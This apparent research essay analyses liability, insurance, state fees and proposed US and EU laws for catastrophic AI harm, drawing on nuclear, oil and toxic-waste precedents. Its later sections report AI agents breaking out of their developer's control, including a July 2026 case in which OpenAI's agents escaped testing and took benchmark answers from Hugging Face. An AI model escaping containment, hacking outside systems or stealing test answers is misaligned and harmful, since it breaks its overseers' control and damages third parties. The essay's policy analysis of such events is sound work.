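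Three optional exclusions that Verisk wrote for general business liability policies came into effect in January 2026. Much of the insurance industry uses Verisk's standard wording. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injuries, property damage and wrongs such as libel that arise from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which includes any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code. The models behind today's agents clearly fit this definition.

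S&P Global reported that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators to let them limit AI claims. *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) reports that by July, state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests, including some from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not mean it has done so. Later that month, Insurance Journal found that nobody yet knew how many insurers had adopted Verisk's wording.

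Some insurers have instead introduced AI liability products. *Acting with AI* (2026) mentions new ones from Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB. Older policies may also still pay for some accidents. For example, cyber or property insurance might cover an AI failure at a logistics platform that disrupts a supply chain, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026).

The new AI exclusions change less for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. Trout notes that existing policies almost certainly already excluded war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Victims of an AI attack on a power grid could therefore have expected little from insurers even before 2025. But if a small company hosts an agent that harms someone, and its policy no longer covers AI, a loss of a few million dollars could make the company judgment-proof.

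### The state as insurer

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes that the government insure disasters that private insurers will not cover, and charge developers in advance. Anyone training a model above a compute threshold would pay a risk-based fee for each training run. In the $10 trillion example, a fair fee would be $10 billion for each year of risk.

A developer cannot use bankruptcy to avoid a fee that it must pay before it starts. The fee also does not depend on a smaller accident happening first, or on anyone surviving to sue. Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either, but the fee is in effect a tax on catastrophic risk and could still discourage developers from taking it. Taxpayers already bear part of this risk for free, because governments cannot credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help, and the fee corrects that subsidy.

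The fee is hard to set before anything has gone wrong. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, then earns a bonus if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put a risk above one in a thousand, but the group expected only 15% to do so, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, experts do best by being honest if they expect most of the others to be honest too. Developers would still want low fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee.

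The method encourages honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong. Trout also recommends basing the fee on compute, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Unless the agency also adjusted the fee for each developer's precautions, a careful company and a reckless one would pay the same for runs of the same size. Weil told AXRP that if regulators could measure a model's risk accurately at release, they could simply decide whether to allow the release. But a fee, unlike that decision, does not require regulators to know how valuable the model is. Even a rough fee would probably be better than charging nothing for the largest risks.

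### Personal and criminal liability

Aguirre's plan includes criminal penalties and would also make executives pay damages personally, but these payments would add little money. A chief executive with $1 billion would add 1% to the sum available from a $100 billion company.

The deterrent effect of prison does not depend on the company's assets. In the first example, refusing the $1 billion precaution saves shareholders money, but a chief executive who could go to prison for refusing it has a strong personal reason to have the company pay for it. The threat of prison could also influence people who are not mainly motivated by money, and Trout sees the leaders of the AI race this way.

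But prosecutors would have to prove extreme carelessness or intent. They might prove this if an executive ignored a clear warning from the safety team, but not if the company took every known precaution and some danger remained.

Criminal law can also apply before any harm occurs. An executive who gives a regulator false test results has already committed an offence, and an inspector or whistleblower might expose it in time to prevent the harm. Criminal law is therefore useful even against disasters that would leave no court to hear a case, but only when someone breaks a rule and the violation is discovered.

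Insurance could weaken the financial part of the threat, because companies commonly buy policies that cover their directors' legal costs and damages. Berkley's exclusion applies to these policies, so it would leave directors more exposed. Directors might respond by making sure nobody sends them written warnings. A statute could reduce that temptation by protecting executives who order thorough tests and act on the results.

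### Which disasters each remedy reaches

The remedies differ most in how they deal with disasters that give no warning:

| Remedy | $20 billion accident at a small developer | $10 trillion disaster after frequent smaller accidents | $10 trillion disaster without warning | Extinction without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | Weak | Very weak | Very weak | None |
| Punitive damages in smaller accidents | Good if the developer can afford the awards | Good if juries estimate the risk well | None | None |
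| Compulsory insurance | Good if insurers will sell it | Very weak | Very weak | None |
| Fee paid to the state in advance | Good if the estimate is sound | Good if the estimate is sound | Good if the estimate is sound | Some, if the estimate is sound |
| Criminal liability | Covers gross misconduct | Covers gross misconduct | Covers gross misconduct | Covers offences discovered beforehand |

A legislature could combine insurance, punitive damages and advance fees. Insurance suits small developers and medium-sized accidents, while punitive damages suit dangers with early warning signs. An advance fee is the only one of the three that still works when there is no warning.

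There are some catastrophes that none of the five can address. Weil notes that officials respond more to politics than to damages, so liability would do little if a government took over the leading laboratories. Liability also cannot deal with harms that result from a long chain of causes. If one company publishes research that helps its rivals catch up, and one of them then rushes out a dangerous system, the victims could not realistically sue the first company.

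The hardest case is a dangerous system that looks safe on all the available evidence. Experts would set a low fee, insurers would charge a low premium, and the executives would have committed no crime. Weil told AXRP that no policy short of an outright ban on certain systems would prevent a disaster in this case.

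## Evidence from nuclear power, oil and toxic waste

Several industries already face strict liability for large hazards or have to buy insurance against them. Their record suggests that liability makes companies more careful but also gives them a reason to move dangerous work into firms that cannot pay damages.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because one accident could have bankrupted them and insurers would cover only part of the risk. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which guarantees some money for victims and limits what the industry has to pay.

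The money comes in two layers. The operator of each site must buy as much private liability insurance as the market offers, which has been $500 million since January 2024. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, no matter whose reactor failed. With about 95 reactors, the total is:

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16.3 billion

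Liability ends at the cap. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims, but nobody is required to pay it. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the harm an accident can do.

The operator's cover pays even if another company, such as the maker of a faulty valve, caused the accident. Operators are also liable for harm done by outsiders if their own security was inadequate. In a serious enough accident, they give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides which accidents qualify, and none has so far, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for that accident, all from the first layer. The Act's strict liability provisions and second layer of money have therefore never been used.

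Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly liable for damages, with no cap. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster of 2011 has come to more than ¥10 trillion, several times the American fund, and the operator, Tepco, survived only because the government supplied the money. Unlimited liability had not made Tepco careful enough either. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that nuclear governance in Japan before the disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. One accident does not prove that liability had no effect, but victims gain little from removing a cap once the damage exceeds what the company owns.

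### Insurers as inspectors

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) focuses on what nuclear insurers do before an accident. Reactor accidents are too rare for insurers to base premiums on past claims, so they model how an accident could happen and send specialised engineers to inspect the plants.

American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on insuring nuclear plants against liability for harm to outsiders. Insurers in most trades hesitate to spend money on safety advice, because rivals can copy it and customers may leave for a less demanding insurer. A monopoly selling compulsory insurance faces neither risk, and American Nuclear Insurers shares its inspection reports and recommendations with the plants.

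The utilities also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry self-regulatory body that also inspects plants. When the managers of one utility ignored the institute's warnings, it took the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

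Nobody knows how many accidents this system has prevented. Every American reactor operates under the Price-Anderson Act and the same federal regulator, so there is no comparison group. Insurance seems to have helped, but it did not produce the system by itself. The industry set up the institute only after Three Mile Island, 22 years after Congress passed the Act, and Trout attributes the institute's success partly to peer pressure and the constant threat of government action.

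### Trout's version for AI

Trout would apply the nuclear model to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developers of the most advanced models would be liable for these events. Their liability would be strict but capped, and they would have to carry insurance.

He would make the insurance compulsory partly because of the winner's curse. If several companies estimate the danger of a new system, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to release first and win the market. The leading company will therefore tend to be one that underestimated the risk. Compulsory insurance makes that company pay a definite premium in advance instead of relying on its own guess.

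Trout argues that a liability cap set well above a company's assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would still let victims collect more than they can now. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only reduce their activity.

For Aguirre, that is an argument against the cap, because he wants companies to build fewer of these systems. The two proposals also differ over who pays. Aguirre proposes joint and several liability, while Trout would hold only the developer liable, which keeps premiums down and reduces litigation. Under Trout's proposal, a careless host would owe nothing to the people it harmed unless its contract with the developer included a penalty.

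The money would also be harder to raise than it was for reactors. Even if insurers covered the first $20 billion, about the most they could offer, five AI companies would each have to pledge $36 billion to make up a $200 billion fund. That is more than 200 times what a utility pledges for a reactor. The nuclear industry's shares are small because so many reactors contribute.

### States that adopted strict liability for toxic waste

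Nuclear power has had too few accidents for statistical analysis, but chemical plants have had thousands. The 1980 US federal law known as Superfund makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the country's worst waste sites. Most states passed "mini-Superfund" laws for the other sites. Twenty-seven states had strict liability by 1987 and forty by 1995, while the rest required proof of negligence.

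Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, used these differences to study whether strict liability makes chemical spills less harmful. They counted the people injured in spills at fixed sites in each state from 1987 to 1995, using reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and controlled for the amount of industry and hazardous waste. The answer depended on the method:

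| Method | Injuries under strict liability, compared with negligence |
|---|---|
| Compare states with similar industry | More than twice as many |
| Also remove fixed differences between states | About 40% more |
| Also model why states adopted strict liability | About half as many |

The first two results may arise because states with many accidents adopt strict liability, rather than because strict liability causes accidents. Alberini and Austin found good evidence for this, since states with more spills and injuries in one year were more likely to have strict liability in the next. They then replaced each state's actual law with its probability of having strict liability, predicted from its earlier record and other characteristics. With this change, the estimated effect of strict liability went from more accidents to fewer.

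That reversal is both the study's main finding and its main weakness. A state that had dangerous plants last year probably still has them, so past injuries are linked to present ones for reasons unrelated to the law. A separate check, using only the states with strict liability, found that injuries fell by about 10% in the first five years, much less than half. The final version, by Alberini and Austin (2002), still concludes that strict liability makes releases rarer and less severe. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

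The federal Superfund law applied in every state throughout the period, so the study measures only the additional effect of state laws on companies that already faced strict liability at the worst sites.

### Moving the danger to small companies

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees. Allied supplied the raw materials and bought the finished product. Kepone dust soon covered the plant's floor, and its fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid. A federal court fined Allied $13.2 million for its own discharges into the James River.

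Alberini and Austin looked for signs that other companies had done the same. In states with strict liability, having 1% more small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of large plants made no difference. In states with negligence rules, the number of large plants mattered instead, and having 1% more of them was associated with 1.73% more injuries. One would expect this pattern if strict liability had pushed risky processes from large companies to small ones.

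The evidence is indirect because the spill reports seldom identified the company responsible. Alberini and Austin also had to judge a firm's size by the number of employees at a plant, and a plant with 15 workers may belong to a very rich corporation. The pattern also varied by substance. Their earlier paper, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1998), found that small firms caused a disproportionate share of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills under strict liability, but found no effect of the law on spills of halogenated solvents.

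In the early 1970s, changes in the law exposed employers to more claims from workers who fell ill years after handling dangerous substances. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, compared how fast small corporations entered different industries and found that entry rose most where workers' exposure to such substances was greatest. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

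An effect that large deserves some suspicion. Companies had other reasons to contract out work in those years, such as avoiding unions, and some of those reasons may have been strongest in the same dirty industries. Austin and Alberini (2001), revising their study of spills, concluded that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown. The two findings concern different laws and harms, so both could be right. Both suggest that dangerous work tends to end up with companies that have few assets to lose.

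### When parent companies gained protection

A large company can get the same protection without selling anything by putting the dangerous work in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent company normally loses only what it invested.

Until 1998, federal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for its subsidiary's pollution under Superfund. Some held the parent liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary, or actually controlled it. Others required something closer to fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parents in about half the country more protection and changed little for the rest.

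Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this ruling to study how companies behave when they have less to lose. They used the toxic emissions that plants reported to the EPA each year from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants that had the same parent, or used the same chemicals, but that the ruling affected differently.

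In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Their output and employment stayed about the same. Most of the increase came from subsidiaries that were already close to insolvency, where a parent's protection is worth most.

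This is stronger evidence than the comparison of state laws, because a court imposed the change on everyone at once and no state chose it in response to its own spills. Its main weakness is that companies report their own emissions. But the EPA audits the figures and punishes false reports, not high emissions, so companies have little reason to lie. Another weakness is that the study measures ordinary releases of waste, and a company that skimps on filters might still take good care to avoid an explosion.

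### Compulsory cover for Texas drillers

The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes a 2001 Texas law that required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers set the price according to a driller's finances and safety record.

A fifth of Texan drillers took in less than $27,000 a year, while plugging one disused well to keep it from leaking into groundwater typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. A driller that small could pump a well dry and abandon it without plugging it.

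Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when they had to buy cover. The state's regulator had assigned each driller a month for renewing its annual licence, and the requirement took effect at the first renewal after February 2002. Drillers could not choose their month, so Boomhower could compare similar companies that became subject to the law at different times. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives these results:

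| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Drillers leaving the industry in the first year | Up 5–7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of drillers | Down about 5% |
| Wells abandoned by departing drillers, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules | Down about 24% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69% |

Nearly all of the change occurred among small companies. Among the smallest fifth of companies, the share leaving the industry rose from 16.5% in 2001 to 28.3% in 2002, while among the largest fifth it barely changed, from 7.0% to 7.1%. The drillers with the worst environmental records were among those that left. Most of their production went to larger companies with better records.

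The blowout figure is the least secure. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual drillers, so the figure compares the whole state before and after the law and would include the effect of anything else that made drilling safer in those years. Relative to neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such law, blowouts fell by 51%, still a very large improvement given that the law did not prescribe drilling methods.

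However, it did not end the avoidance of liability. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells change hands in a typical year, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), NBER's summary of the paper. The least valuable wells change hands most often, usually going to a smaller company. Five years after a sale, a disused well was 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one that had stayed with its owner.

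Some of these sales make sense, since a small company with low costs can keep an old well going for longer. The wells that companies choose to sell may also be worse in ways the data do not record. But wells that passed to small firms were especially unlikely to be plugged, which suggests that companies sell at least partly to avoid the cost of plugging.

### Which findings apply to AI

The success in Texas depended on the losses being small. An insurer could cover the whole cost of a driller's neglected wells, so the premium could reflect nearly all the harm. Reactor accidents were too large to insure this way, which is why nuclear liability has a second layer and a cap. An AI disaster costing trillions would be even harder to insure. But Texas is a reasonable guide for a small company whose agent might do a few million dollars of damage.

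Insurers also understood the risks they were pricing. Oil insurers could consult drillers' safety records and knew how wells leak. Nuclear insurers had almost no accidents to learn from, but their engineers understood how a reactor overheats, and a plant keeps much the same design for decades. AI insurers would have neither a comparable safety record nor a stable, well-understood technology to rely on, although their inspectors could still usefully check whether a company isolates its test systems and watches its agents closely.

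The studies provide stronger evidence that liability makes companies more careful than that it stops them from engaging in dangerous activities. When parent companies gained protection from liability, they put less effort into reducing pollution but did not increase production. In Texas, some small drillers left the business, and most of their production moved to other companies. Neither case resembles a rich industry abandoning its most promising product, which is what Aguirre hopes for.

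The origin of the Price-Anderson Act comes closest to showing that heavy liability can stop companies from building a technology they cannot insure. Electricity companies told Congress that they would not build reactors while they faced unlimited claims. They had an interest in saying so, but insurers would not cover the full risk, and liability was plausibly holding the industry back. It did not do so for long, because the government wanted reactors and removed the obstacle. A government that saw advanced AI as essential to its economy or security could do the same to Aguirre's rule, most naturally by capping liability.

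AI companies could probably also use thinly funded companies to avoid liability. This tactic requires only that a company with few assets can do the dangerous work, so it does not depend on accident records, known mechanisms or bounded losses. Such a company could not afford to train a leading AI model, but it could easily host or fine-tune one. Life Sciences needed a factory to make Kepone, whereas an AI company can copy a finished model to a new subsidiary in hours and run it on rented computers.

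Part of Ringleb and Wiggins's explanation is that occupational cancers take decades to appear, which gave companies time to dissolve or move their assets before anyone sued. This fits AI less well, because an agent that shuts down a hospital does its damage immediately. The delay could still be long when a company has published a model's weights, since someone may misuse the model years later.

Aguirre's joint and several liability would block the simplest version of the manoeuvre, because a large developer would have to pay for what its small partners did with its model. But his provisions do not mention parent companies. If a developer kept its model in a subsidiary with little money, victims could reach the parent only by showing that it had also created, provided or hosted the system. A statute could close this gap by adopting the test that the Supreme Court rejected in *Bestfoods*, which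 would hold a parent liable whenever it had the power to control the subsidiary's work. It could also keep a developer liable after it sells a model, so that it could not escape liability by selling to a poorer company.

Texas also tied its requirement to the annual licence, so a driller without cover could not legally keep pumping. A licence for advanced AI systems could carry the same condition. It would have to apply to hosts and fine-tuners as well as developers, or the companies least able to pay damages would take over those parts of the business.

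## How proposed laws place liability for AI harm

Aguirre's rule makes liability depend on a system's traits. Lawmakers have mostly preferred other triggers: the compute a developer uses, a defect in the product, a failure to take care, or the size of the harm. A developer can check its compute before release, and can also check its system's traits if the tests are good enough. It learns the size of the harm only after an accident, and a court may take years longer to decide whether the product was defective or the developer was careless.

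### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute published the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act, or ARCH Act, in July 2026. It is a model bill, so it has no force unless a state passes it. Its central clause resembles Aguirre's: developing, training and releasing a frontier model (one of the most advanced) becomes an abnormally dangerous activity, and developers are strictly, jointly and severally liable. But although Aguirre heads the institute, the bill has no autonomy test, and it covers only disasters. The Future of Life Institute sets four conditions:

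- Compute: the developer has carried out or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure is in square brackets, which invites each state to choose its own.
- Generality: the model can perform tasks in at least two domains of human thought, such as language, reasoning, analysis or planning.
- Capability: the model is capable of causing a catastrophe.
- Harm: the model has caused at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

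The conditions on generality and capability exclude very few models. Any chatbot meets the generality condition because it uses both language and reasoning, and a model that causes a catastrophe meets the capability condition by doing so. In practice, liability depends on the developer's compute and the size of the harm.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary of the bill, describes the covered models as trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill itself is broader. It applies the threshold to the developer, so a company that has done one training run above the threshold would also be liable for harm done by its smaller models. This would avoid the main weakness of Aguirre's compute safe harbour, which is that developers could escape liability by training models more efficiently. The institute should correct whichever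 document doesn't reflect its intent.

Leaving out autonomy has the clear advantage of covering passive chatbots. A passive chatbot could help someone develop a bioweapon, which is the institute's own example of a catastrophe. Aguirre would leave the chatbot's developer under negligence law, while the ARCH Act would hold the developer strictly liable. A developer also cannot defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

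The disadvantage is that a developer gains nothing by making its system passive, although that is the choice Aguirre most wants to reward. It benefits only from removing generality, because the bill excludes a model designed and deployed for a single, well-defined task in a constrained environment. Even this exclusion needs redrafting, because it removes such a model from the category of "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines, while strict liability applies to a "frontier AI model". A court would probably treat the two terms as the same.

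Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. If a developer's medical assistant caused 60 deaths and its agents caused another 45 within a year, every family could sue without proving fault. If one developer had caused the 60 deaths and another the 45, neither developer would be covered. The $900 million warehouse loss in the earlier example would not be covered either, unless the owners could show that losing so much food and medicine had disrupted critical infrastructure.

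The bill contains no safe harbour, so a developer cannot return to negligence law through testing, certification or regulatory approval, however good its safety case. It can still argue that the harm was too small, that its model did not cause it, or that its own contribution was not a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible. Without a safe harbour, nobody has to judge safety claims, which makes the bill much simpler to administer than Aguirre's regime, but developers also have one less reason to show evidence to an auditor.

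The model bill places its liability only on frontier developers. It exempts independent companies that host, resell, deploy or build products on a model, as well as suppliers of datasets and computing power, end users, and accredited universities. These groups remain liable under other laws. The institute argues that small companies can do little to test or repair a model they did not train. Aguirre's essay proposes making hosts strictly liable, which would give victims someone else to sue if the developer goes bankrupt. The model bill lacks that protection and does not require developers to carry insurance instead.

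A parent company counts as a developer if it has day-to-day managerial authority over how a subsidiary develops, trains, tests or releases models. This is better than Aguirre, who doesn't address parent companies, but a parent could avoid counting as a developer by leaving those day-to-day decisions to the subsidiary's managers.

The ARCH Act would also restrict contracts that shift the cost of an accident to someone else. If a start-up that makes hospital software agreed to cover its AI supplier's legal costs and damages, that indemnity clause would be void for claims under the Act, even if the companies signed it before the harm occurred. Developers also could not use their terms of service to force victims into private arbitration or limit what they can recover. Without these rules, a large developer could use its bargaining power to pass strict liability on to the companies the bill is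 meant to protect.

The bill would work best as a deterrent for disasters costing between $1 billion and the total value of the developer's assets. A developer could not pay for all the damage from a larger disaster. Negligence law would still apply to smaller accidents, so a careful developer would owe nothing for the ones Weil wants to use as warnings. An attorney general can seek injunctions, but the bill forbids no conduct, so it is unclear what a court could order a developer to stop before a catastrophe. A state's law would apply wherever the harm occurred, as long as people could use the model in that state, and developers would surely challenge this in court.

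### Laws about defective products

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, where parents can sue the maker if the car injures their child. The bill covers almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include a spam filter, regardless of the software's compute or traits or the size of the harm.

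The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would let victims sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for a broken promise whether or not it was careless, and strictly liable for a dangerous defect even if it "exercised all possible care". But the victim would still have to prove the broken promise or the defect, which Aguirre's rule would not require.

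The bill's test for design is whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If an agent deletes a law firm's files, the firm could argue that the developer should have included a confirmation step. This test is close to asking whether the developer was careless. However, the bill links the test to claims of careless design and leaves unclear whether victims must also meet it when they claim a dangerous defect. If they don't have to, the bill is considerably stricter than ordinary American product law. A judge could also infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects usually cause, which would help victims when nobody can explain the model's behaviour.

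The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists causation, evolving designs and responsibility shared among several parties as remaining difficulties. The bill addresses some cases of shared responsibility. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim can recover from the deployer what the developer would have owed. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss from the case any deployer that has done nothing wrong. This is a sensible compromise between the ARCH Act's exemption for hosts and Aguirre's demand that they pay from the start.

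Autonomy reappears in a companion to the ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would classify frontier models as products and ask, among other things, whether people could control them. The expected controls depend on how the model works:

| How the model operates | Control a court would look for |
|---|---|
| Interactively, with a person directing it | Approval of each action or output |
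| Under human supervision | Live monitoring and a way to intervene |
| Autonomously within a bounded domain | Limits set during design, continued monitoring, and a way to change or stop the model |

Under the companion bill, a control that nobody could use in realistic conditions would not protect the developer from liability. For example, an approval button is of little use if the agent makes 500 requests an hour. The bill treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which avoids the sharp threshold in Aguirre's scheme, but the victim has to win an argument about the quality of the controls. Developers must keep records of tests, incidents and the model's behaviour for at least six years, and a court may hold missing records against them.

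The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Judges can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. AI developers would be tempted to use this defence, but their own published warnings would undermine it.

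The EU's Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped companies as well. It kept the requirement of fault, but once a victim had shown a relevant breach of duty, courts could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European companies harmed by AI therefore still depend on each country's negligence law.

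### Bills about agents that hack

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, requires prosecutors to prove that someone knew the access was unauthorised, which is easier to apply to human hackers than to software. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit says he would not bring a charge under the current statute for the recent intrusions. The privacy lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees in part. He thinks only the first company whose agents broke out could say it had no idea they might, because after several incidents such ignorance is no longer believable.

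*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable. Two proposals from October 2026 are meant to close this gap.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking law. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. This standard is ordinary carelessness, which is unusually low for a crime. Operators would be liable for deploying agents recklessly, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Murphy said executives could go to prison.

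Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. On 1 October, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had. A day later, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described the bill as planned.

The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is closer to Aguirre's idea. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. It would make developers pay for harm done by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. A third party is someone who never agreed to deal with the agent, such as the owner of a hacked website. The draft focuses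 on agents and so singles out autonomy, the trait missing from the ARCH Act.

### A shield in Illinois

Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would instead protect developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Under the bill, a frontier model is one that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

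Illinois's SB 3444 uses nearly the same thresholds as the ARCH Act, but it reduces liability above them, while the ARCH Act increases it. Suppose a developer carelessly, but not recklessly, releases an agent that kills people. Under SB 3444, the developer could owe damages for 99 deaths but nothing for 100. Under the ARCH Act, families would have to prove carelessness if 99 people died but not if 100 did. SB 3444 therefore removes the threat of damages for the most harmful accidents, in return for reports that a developer might have published anyway. Aguirre's safe harbours require far more evidence and still leave the developer liable for negligence.

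| Proposal | Trigger | Who pays | Standard | Main defence | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Developer's compute, generality, catastrophic harm | Frontier developers | Strict | Model did not cause the harm, or harm was too small | Model bill |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Defect in a powerful general model | Developers, distributors and deployers | State product law with added factors | Someone else substantially altered the model | Model bill |
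| AI LEAD Act | Defect or carelessness in any AI system | Developers, sometimes deployers | Strict for dangerous defects and broken promises, otherwise negligence | No defect, no broken promise and reasonable care | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by an agent | Developers and operators | Carelessness for developers, recklessness for operators | Reasonable safeguards | Announced; reports differ on introduction |
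| CLAIM Act | Harm by an agent | Developers | Strict | Agent did not cause the harm | Discussion draft |
| SB 3444 | Catastrophic harm | Developers that lose the shield | Intent or recklessness | Published reports | Not enacted |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Defect | Manufacturers, sometimes importers and others | Strict once a defect exists | Defect was undiscoverable | National laws due by 9 December |
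| EU AI Liability Directive | Fault | Whoever was at fault | Negligence with presumed causation | Disproving the presumed link | Withdrawn |

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion shows how much the choice of trigger for liability matters. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing and took benchmark answers from Hugging Face, and nobody was physically hurt. LaCasse, linking to OpenAI's account, puts the number of agents at about 1,000, while 葉 gives about 1,200, but the number doesn't affect any of the legal results.

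Causation is easy to establish here because OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents were its own. No customer gave the order, and no other company had modified the model. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published reports would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The following table assumes that each law was in force at the time and that Hugging Face sued for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage.

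| Law | Likely result for Hugging Face | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Current hacking law | Weak claim | Nobody at OpenAI intended the intrusion |
| Current negligence law | Plausible claim | OpenAI's precautions were poor, but the loss may be purely financial |
| Aguirre's regime | OpenAI pays, unless it has a safe harbour | The agents probably had all three traits, and any harm counts |
| ARCH Act | No claim | The harm was far too small |
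| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Doubtful claim | OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them |
| AI LEAD Act | Plausible claim | Careless testing counts as careless design |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Good claim if precautions were unreasonable | OpenAI should have known the agents could hack |
| CLAIM Act | OpenAI probably pays | Reasonable care is no excuse |
| SB 3444 | Same as under current law | The harm was too small for the shield to apply |
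| EU Product Liability Directive | No claim | Hugging Face is a company |

The Future of Life Institute's bill, the ARCH Act, would have no effect on the best-known case of agents escaping their developer's control, which is awkward for the institute. The institute could reply that negligence law is good enough for losses of this size. That may be true for Hugging Face, because OpenAI's safeguards were weak, but negligence law would not help the victim of an equally damaging escape from a well-run laboratory.

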